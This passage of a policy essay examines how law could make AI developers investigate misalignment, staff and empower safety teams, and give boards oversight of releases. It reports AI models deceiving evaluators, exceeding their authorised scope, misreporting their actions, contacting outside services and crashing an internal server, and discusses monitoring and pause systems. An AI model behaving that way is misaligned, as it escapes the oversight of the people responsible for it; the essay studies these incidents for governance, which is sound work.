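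The last column of the table gives the expected penalty for faking above which a real investigation becomes the better choice. Without a penalty for inaction, the net cost is $6.5 million for a real investigation and $0.5 million for a sham, so the threshold is the difference, $6 million. In the last row, the threshold is $66 million. Raising P1 does not help, because a firm that fakes successfully avoids it.

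A sham investigation would be unusually hard to detect in alignment work, because sincere ones often find nothing serious either. In the example, 70% of real investigations end with a minor fix, and a sham could easily report one too. If half of all developers faked their investigations, about 59% of the reports without a serious finding would be fake (0.5 ÷ 0.85). Reading such a report would therefore tell an inspector very little about whether the developer had really investigated.

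A manager can turn an investigation into a sham without anyone lying, by giving it a small budget, a short deadline and last year's tests. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, calls this "symbolic compliance". It cites legal scholarship showing that vague mandates encourage firms to set up procedures that courts then accept as evidence of diligence. If so, a sham may help the firm defend itself in lawsuits as well as avoid fines.

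A legislature can raise the expected penalty for faking by increasing the fine or making detection more likely. Coglianese and Lazer focus mostly on detection. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, having an independent party measure some of the data, and making the planning process transparent enough that the regulator can evaluate the data for itself. They also suggest punishing falsification, but that penalty would not apply to a manager who had merely kept the budget small.

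### Fines, lawsuits and sincere concern

The American fines are small compared with these thresholds. Even if detection were certain, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a net cost of $6.5 million unless a court counted at least seven violations. New York's $3 million fine for later violations makes little difference. A California developer may also owe nothing for skipping an investigation that it never promised in its framework.

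European fines could be large enough. A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of paying that much, the expected penalty would be $60 million, well above the first two thresholds for P1 in the table and slightly below the third. But a fine for failing to investigate won't deter sham investigations unless the regulator can detect them.

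Firms also have to consider their reputation. Customers may leave a developer that faked an investigation, but they may also leave one that announces a serious fault. In the example, every $10 million that such an announcement would cost adds $3 million to the cost of investigating.

Liability can work better, provided it does not depend on whether the firm investigated. Suppose there are no fines, but leaving the serious fault in place would cost the firm an average of $250 million in damages to victims, whether or not it had investigated. Not investigating then carries a 30% chance of losing $250 million, an expected cost of $75 million. Investigating and repairing the fault costs $66.5 million on balance, so the firm investigates without a mandate and gains nothing from a sham investigation. A $250 million penalty for inaction had the opposite effect because only firms that had investigated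 could incur it.

Liability works less neatly in practice. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, point out that it applies only after somebody has been harmed, and that victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm or that the developer could have foreseen it. A firm may also be "judgment-proof", or unable to pay what a court awards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) discusses this as one of the distortions that may affect the frontier AI industry. An internal report that documents a fault may be the best evidence against the company that wrote it, in which case liability again discourages companies from looking for faults.

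Some managers want to avoid building a dangerous model. If they would give up $250 million to avoid leaving the serious fault in place, they behave like the firm that faces $250 million in damages, and need no law to make them investigate. A mandate could still help them, because part of the $200 million cost of delay presumably comes from rivals who do not delay, and that part should shrink if the rivals have to make similar repairs. Coglianese and Lazer also mention the possibility that regulation works by drawing managers' attention to something they had neglected. This may be the best hope for these laws at a company whose leaders mean well but are very busy.

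### Applying the approach to AI companies

Coglianese and Crum contrast fixed rules, which they call "guardrails", with "leashes", which give the technology room to move under human oversight. Under their proposal, a developer would document what its system is for and how it might fail, set up routines to find and reduce the risks, and repeat these steps as the system changes. Regulators could see the documentation and require adversarial testing during training, and outside auditors could examine the plans.

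The best argument for management-based regulation in *Regulating Multifunctionality* is that the alternatives all work poorly for general-purpose models. Regulators know too little to prescribe designs. Performance standards require problems that can be specified in advance, and firms can game disclosed test scores. Liability is imposed only after harm occurs. The paper still supports using these tools where they fit, such as a standard test for an AI-assisted braking system, but it regards management-based regulation as arguably the only strategy equipped for such varied technology.

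It is less clear that management requirements would work against misalignment. Coglianese and Crum distinguish a firm with bad aims, a firm with good aims that has trained its system badly, and a system that defies both the firm and the regulator. Planning should help most with bad training, because the firm wants the same thing as the public and may only need to look harder for problems. If the system defies its developer, the developer's own oversight has already failed to some extent. Coglianese and Crum also want some form of auditing, because without continuing supervision firms may "go through the motions" when they produce their analyses.

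To decide which companies such duties should cover, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which the law applies based on a characteristic of the company rather than of one of its models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

One reason is the incentive problem that Coglianese and Lazer identified. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law covering only developers whose models had dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties, since a bad finding would add the cost of regulation to the cost of fixing the model. A law that applies above a spending threshold avoids this problem because it covers developers whatever they find, but penalties for ignoring a finding can still discourage them from looking.

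Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks belong to the company as a whole. A developer might use a misaligned model to train its successors or to monitor the company's own security, and the fault could then spread well beyond that model. The developer might also quietly abolish an internal safeguard, which a rule about models would not cover. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast both with drug makers, whose drugs do not usually become more dangerous after they ship. The comparison fits misalignment fairly well, particularly when a developer uses its models internally before anyone outside has seen them.

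A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies below the threshold. They also take no position on what covered companies should have to do, but offer possibilities ranging from disclosure, to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

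### Recognising good management

Coglianese and Lazer raise a serious objection to their own theory when they observe that the conditions that prevent a government from setting technological or performance standards may also prevent it from determining what good management is. If nobody knows which methods produce an aligned model, it is hard to see how an official could tell a good plan for producing one from a bad plan.

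Schuett and colleagues assume that judging a practice is easier than prescribing it, which partly answers this objection. They add that regulators can consult independent experts where they lack expertise, and that developers could submit a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. An official who could not have written the argument may still notice that a step is missing. This is plausible for gross failures, since an official does not need a theory of alignment to see that a developer ran no tests on a model it uses internally, or that it dropped an inquiry when the results became inconvenient. Choosing between two serious plans is much harder, and the official may have to rely on the same small group of experts who advise the developers.

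More detailed rules would help inspectors but give up some of the flexibility that justified the approach. Massachusetts asks for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which leaves much open to dispute. The US Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must address, including emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal limits. Some regulators combine a general duty with detailed, non-binding guidance, much as the European Code does with its model arrangement of responsibilities. Firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, but they can still defend a different method.

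A comparable list for alignment could name subjects without prescribing answers. It might require a developer to state which behaviours its training rewards, how it looks for faults that a model would not show in testing, and what finding would make it stop. Inspectors could check whether the answers are specific and whether the company's conduct matches them. They could also plant a fault in a model and see whether the safety team finds it. Failure would reveal a weakness in the team's search, but a team that succeeded might still miss a fault that nobody had planted.

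## Staffing and authority of safety teams

A safety team needs enough resources to find faults, planted or real, and enough authority to get its findings acted on. A legislature could require companies to give the team a minimum level of resources and its leader a formal role in release decisions. If either rule were badly drafted, a company could comply without changing much.

### People, money and computing power

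Headcount is the simplest measure. A law might require at least 10% of a developer's research staff to work on safety, and an inspector could check this against the payroll, but the result depends on which jobs count as safety work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff, of whom 40 study misalignment. Another 25 block abusive accounts, 20 protect the models from theft and 15 train them to refuse dangerous requests. If the company puts all of these people in a department called Safety, it reaches 10% without adding anyone to the 40 who study misalignment.

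This would be hard to punish because it would not be dishonest. A narrower definition would help, but much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research and became one of the ways companies made chatbots good enough to sell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes better reward models, which score a model's behaviour in training, among the company's core alignment techniques. They probably improve the product too, since a model that cannot fool the reward model has to do the task to score well. A company could list such work under whichever heading gave it a legal advantage.

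A share of the budget covers more than headcount does because it includes equipment and contracts with outside testers. The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The article estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. The proposed spending category is deliberately broad, so a company could get part of the way to a third without hiring anyone to study misalignment.

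A budget share also depends on what the company counts as research. A developer that spends $300 million on safety out of a $3 billion research budget has a share of 10%. If its accountants reclassify $2 billion of model training as product engineering, the share rises to 30% without any increase in safety spending. The problem is manageable, since tax authorities already argue with companies over what counts as research, but resolving these disputes takes a long time.

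Computing power may be the most useful of the three to reserve, because alignment experiments on large models need a great deal of it and data centres can log which job used which chips. But monitoring could take up much of the reserved share. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. If a developer uses 60 of every 100 units to run models under such monitoring, the monitoring takes another 12. A law that reserved 20 units for "safety" would then leave only 8 for alignment experiments and other safety work.

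Monitoring is worth funding, but it mostly catches bad behaviour in a model that already exists. Other safety work, such as the experiment on o3 checkpoints, investigates how training produces the behaviour. A law that put both in one category would let monitoring displace this research.

### When AI systems do the research

Headcount becomes a worse measure of effort as AI systems take over more of the work, because it doesn't include what those systems do. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and expects models to do most of its security work soon.

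One could try to count the agents' work as well:

safety share of research effort = (*h* + *a*) ÷ (*H* + *A*)

Here *h* is the number of people working on safety and *H* is the whole research staff, while *a* and *A* are the work AI systems do on safety and on all research, measured in the number of people needed to do it. A developer might have 100 safety staff out of 1,000 researchers, and AI agents that do the work of 9,000 more. If 2% of the agents' work goes to safety, *a* is 180, and safety's share of all research is 280 ÷ 10,000, or 2.8%, although safety staff are 10% of the research staff. If the developer then dismisses 500 researchers who do not work on safety, safety staff become 20% of the research staff, but safety's share of all research rises only to about 2.9%.

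The error can also go the other way, since a small safety team might direct a very large number of agents. However, no inspector could measure *a* and *A* with much confidence. The quality of the agents' work is also uncertain, because misaligned agents may do the safety research badly or misreport it. People therefore still have to check the work, and ARI's proposed reports on human review would be more informative than a headcount.

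A requirement to reserve a share of computing power for safety research works better than a staffing requirement once research is automated, because AI agents doing safety and capabilities research run on the same chips. The share still needs a narrow definition, which the most prominent attempt lacked.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date".

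The last three words make a large difference. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by then could supply 100 units of computing a year, and that its supply doubled every year afterwards. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800, or 1,500 units. If the pledge meant 20 units in total, the team would get 1.3% of that. If it meant 20 units each year, the team would get 5.3%. Many readers probably took it to mean 20% of everything, which would be 300 units. (The growth rate is hypothetical, but any fast growth gives a similar result.)

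Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team did not come close to receiving 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, but when Leike left the company in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

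This was one company's pledge, and it had no legal force. A developer that put the same promise in its framework today would have to keep it under California law, although its lawyers could argue about what the promise meant. The reports suggest a better measure. A law could require the company to record how much computing power its safety team requested, how much it received and how long it waited. Relabelling would be harder because the record starts with a request from the people who do the work, though managers could still discourage the team from asking.

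Such a record would also show where a company deserves credit. For example, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026.

### Safety teams in 2026

Developers do not routinely publish the size of their safety teams, and many of the available figures are old or come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In the same month, Google DeepMind's alignment researchers reported that their team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far in 2024. Both sets of figures depend on who is counted, and neither is a good guide to team sizes in late 2026.

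A recent dispute at OpenAI shows that even an accurate count of safety staff reveals little about how well they can oversee risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now have separate responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI adds that its research leaders for these subjects report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the number of safety staff may be unchanged, but Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. That would matter for misalignment, which can make several other risks worse at once. However, specialists who work alongside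 the developers may learn of problems sooner.

The sacrifices a company makes for safety are probably better evidence of its safety team's standing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and on August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is a much larger sacrifice than most staffing rules would impose. But OpenAI made it after a serious incident, when it had early evidence that its next model might reach the highest category of cyber risk, so it is weaker evidence of a safety team's standing in ordinary times.

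### Advice, sign-off and veto

A safety officer can have three kinds of formal power over a release. An officer with a right to give advice tells the decision-maker what the evidence shows, but the decision-maker may go ahead anyway. If the officer's sign-off is required, the release cannot go ahead until the officer approves it. If the officer has a veto, the release goes ahead unless the officer objects, and no manager can override the objection.

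If a safety officer doesn't respond, a model can be released when the officer only has a veto, but not when the officer's sign-off is required. An overworked officer with a veto may therefore let a dangerous model through by failing to object in time. An overworked officer who has to sign will instead delay harmless models. Managers waiting for approval then have a reason to fund the safety team properly, but also a reason to press for a quick signature.

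Both powers depend on the officer's job security. If a delay would cost $200 million, the company could dismiss a stubborn officer with severance worth a small fraction of that sum and appoint someone more agreeable. The officer presumably knows this and may never refuse, so a company can have a strict sign-off rule and no recorded conflicts but very little restraint.

### How three developers decide on a release

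Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a release decision has four main steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They report the results and, where it is capable enough to need safeguards, describe how well those work and what risk remains.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others.
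3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model.
4. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group can therefore only advise. OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who wants another term has some reason not to antagonize the leadership. However, employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which would make it harder for the leadership to overrule the group without the staff finding out.

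Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with California's law, the company does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This rule depends on someone's judgment of what is acceptable, and for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the framework refers readers back to the four steps above, in which the chief executive accepts the risk. OpenAI could thus release a model against its safety group's advice, or without asking for it, and probably still comply with its published framework.

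OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds earlier decision points. The company now distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞. Internal deployment is especially important for misalignment because employees then use the model outside its isolated environment, where it has access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The safety group "may" check these decisions, so its role remains advisory and, it seems, optional.

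In the system OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This default is valuable when the evidence is unclear, because staff do not need to prove danger to stop the work.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by a wide margin. OpenAI then went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also now has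 a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so the slow part is now the human decision to give that instruction.

Anthropic came closer to a required sign-off in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), which it has since replaced. Staff reported on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to proceed. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and with a trust that elects some of the directors. Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is unusually hard to push aside, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the models under review. The arrangement that the European Code gives as a model avoids this conflict by assigning the two jobs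 to different people.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) requires an appropriate governance body to judge the safety case adequate before the company widely releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Giving this decision to a committee protects individuals from pressure to some extent, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to know who would have had to object.

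Other developers' policies are often vaguer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of twelve published policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and that all twelve included some form of accountability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Many companies had therefore written down when a release should stop without making it clear who would stop it. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three others scored above zero. A company may behave better or worse than its policy, and several of these policies have changed since.

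### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

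These are tests of alignment, and the case shows that they can stop a commercial release even though no law requires it. This counts against the view that safety teams at AI companies have no influence.

It is much less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly and may have made it, recommended it or only announced it. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model, what it recommended, or whether the board took part. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee, who could have been Jain.

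It is also unclear whether this procedure applied. Deception is not one of the framework's three tracked categories of risk, although OpenAI lists minimal signs of deception among the evidence that a model is safe enough. The company may instead have relied on its broader framework, which covers loss of control, or on the stronger evidence of alignment that it had begun to require in August. The uncertainty matters for legislation because lawmakers could copy a rule that let the head of safety block the release, but would have no rule to copy if the chief executive simply chose to listen.

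The decision was also easier than some others would be. The predecessor did better on both evaluations, so OpenAI could keep offering a safer model while it worked on the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it has since released. Customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions and misreport what they did, so the company's commercial interest was at least partly aligned with public safety. The break-in at Hugging Face had also happened less than three months earlier. Such a decision would be harder if customers never noticed the fault and the company badly needed the model because a rival had just released a better one.

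OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and other cases may never have become public. If safety staff object to ten releases and are overruled on nine, outsiders may hear only about the one they stopped. A single success is therefore little evidence of how often alignment concerns prevail. A regulator would learn more from a duty to record overruled objections than from a duty to employ the people who make them.

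On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then make some decisions earlier, when it has spent less on the model and has not yet promised it to anyone. A safety officer with limited power would probably be more effective at that stage than a month before the launch.

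### Officers whom the law protects

No American AI law gives safety staff a protected position in company decisions, but such posts exist in two other fields. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, many organizations must appoint a data protection officer to advise on privacy law and monitor compliance. The employer must provide the necessary resources and may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. If OpenAI's advisers had the same protection, they would not depend on the leadership's goodwill from year to year.

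Although the law protects the data protection officer, the officer can only advise. Management may act against that advice, and official guidance merely recommends that it record its reasons.

The European Data Protection Board coordinated a review of these officers in 2023, in which 25 national authorities received more than 17,000 responses. Its report, published in January 2024, is fairly encouraging about independence, since most of the officers who responded said they had clearly defined tasks and received no instructions on how to carry them out. But the authorities also found organizations that gave their officers too few resources, gave them conflicting duties or kept them away from top management. Some had not appointed an officer when the law required one.

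The review relied heavily on what people said about their own positions, and an officer under pressure might hesitate to admit it on an official questionnaire. It is still reasonable evidence that a law can create many advisers who feel free to speak. It did not measure whether organizations with more independent officers handled personal data better, so it provides no evidence either way on whether their advice prevents harm.

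Some of the disputes over data protection officers would probably recur with safety officers at AI companies. In 2022, Berlin's data protection authority fined a company €525,000 because its officer also managed two firms that processed data for it, and so had to supervise his own decisions. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German employer that had dismissed its officer as part of a restructuring. The court accepted that a country may go further than the EU's data protection regulation and forbid dismissing these officers without just cause, provided this does not undermine the regulation's aims. A rule that only forbids dismissing a safety officer for doing the job could fail to protect one dismissed in a restructuring, whether the developer had ordinary reasons for restructuring or used it as a pretext.

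Banks offer better evidence on results. Large banks have a chief risk officer, whose job is to keep lending and trading from endangering the bank. US Federal Reserve rules require the officer at the largest banks to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. European banking law bars banks from removing the officer without the approval of the directors who supervise management.

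Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether the strength of this function made a difference. They used public filings to build an index for more than seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Pay is a fair sign of whether colleagues have to take the officer seriously.

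Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better operating and stock market performance. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

A cautious chief executive might both pay a risk officer well and avoid risky mortgages, so a strong risk officer may be a sign of a bank's caution rather than the cause of it. If so, a law that forced reckless banks to appoint one would reduce losses much less than the correlation suggests. Comparing the index with risk a year later makes it less likely that the losses shaped the index, but a lasting difference in how the banks' leaders thought could still explain the correlation. The index also combines the officer with the board committee, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

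*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Here too, the reporting line may not be the cause, since a board that has the risk officer report to it directly may be more careful in other ways. But the finding fits the argument about job security, because an officer who reports only to the chief executive has to challenge the person who controls their career.

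Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a more worrying result in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study of 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. They argue that appointing a chief risk officer encouraged banks to use more of the new and risky derivatives. They suggest that risk officers wanted to show they could increase profits, and that trading managers watched their own risks less carefully once somebody else had that job. This result is also a correlation, and banks may have appointed officers because they already planned to trade more. The result is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding if a powerful officer restrains risk while a weak one mainly reassures everybody else.

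The second mechanism could easily occur at an AI company. Researchers who think a safety team will catch any misalignment may not look as hard for it in their own training runs, where they are often best placed to notice it. A small team with an impressive title and no power to delay a release could then make the company less careful than before. A staffing law can reduce this danger by keeping the executives who run research responsible for the risks they create, as the European Code's model arrangement does. It can also give the safety officer enough power to delay the work of researchers who ignore a problem.

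## Oversight by the board of directors

Shareholders, or whoever else holds the voting rights, elect a board of directors to supervise a company's managers. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, but they have powers over the chief executive that no employee has. A safety officer still gains little by reporting to the board if the directors are poorly informed or unwilling to confront the chief executive.

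### What a board can do that managers cannot

Directors can dismiss the chief executive, set limits on management, and demand information from anyone in the company. David Schizer, an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's work. According to Piedmont Exedra, he added that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the organization's mission.

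OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The power to dismiss a CEO is thus weaker than it looks when employees can leave in protest. Holding back a single model should be easier for a board, because it does not put the whole company at risk.

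Directors need technical understanding and some independence from the company to use even this smaller power. A director who saw the low cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's comparison should have known to ask whether the model could tell it was being tested. Directors also need information that managers have not filtered. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

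Directors who are both independent and technically expert are hard to find, because most people who understand frontier models work for developers, invest in them or sell to them. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has never been an OpenAI executive, but he also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. This overlap suggests how small the pool of candidates is, though it is not evidence of bias in either role.

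Large companies usually deal with the filtering problem through internal audit, a unit that checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set one up. A chief audit executive would propose a work plan for the board to approve. The auditors could then examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's governance, including whether managers had overridden a release rule.

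Audits of governance are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they would not reveal that a model is misaligned. Audits of models are more direct, but they need scarce specialists and soon go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases, all after they had happened. Internal audit is probably most useful to directors for the simpler task of checking whether managers have told them about every serious objection from the safety team. An auditor can do this by comparing the team's files with the board's papers, without judging whether the objections were right.

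### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to remove the nonprofit from control of its business. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan together for a year. In October 2025, both agreed not to object to a revised structure in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit.

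The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the safety conditions attached to the recapitalization, which amount to an organizational requirement for a single company. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board.

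The committee can order safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It could therefore stop the release of a deceptive model, even though the Preparedness Framework does not track deception as a risk category.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has to approve each release, as the phrase suggests, or only has a veto.

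The memorandum is harder to escape than a safety framework under California's SB 53, which a developer can rewrite on its own. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office can also hire experts to review certain major changes, such as a change of control, at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI promises that the committee will keep its power to halt releases, but the same paragraph requires only advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. A court might have to decide how far the nonprofit's board could narrow that power.

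When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026 partly counters this claim. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

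This is the best available evidence that a board committee can delay a frontier model, but it is incomplete. The dates of the delays and the reasons for them are not public, and the delays may have come before the 2025 conditions. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The committee's limited access to information is a more serious weakness. Kolter may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety. A warning that never reaches those directors will not reach him this way. Much happened below board level in the months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's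 responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

A committee with its own staff might have asked about the crashed server. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. This seems to be partly the nonprofit's own choice, because the California Attorney General's terms require the corporation to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree about how much that is.

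The nonprofit's board, however, consists almost entirely of the corporation's directors. In September, Kolter was still its only member who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The conditions required a second such member by late October, but the two directors whom OpenAI added in July joined both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A director on both boards must ignore profit when deciding about safety but consider it in the rest of the meeting. The rule may still change what people are willing to argue aloud, but a director who wants a quick release can defend it in terms of the mission, for instance by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

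In October 2026 the committee received a warning that had not passed through management. It came from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the committee and two other bodies, they wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They could write so freely partly because they had already lost their jobs.

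### Anthropic's trust and Meta's board

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on its board instead of over individual releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its November stock market offering, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original aim as committing the company to safety while letting investors profit.

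A second special share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the board to put profit first, however many shares they buy. This protects a cautious board from impatient investors, but not from the founders. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

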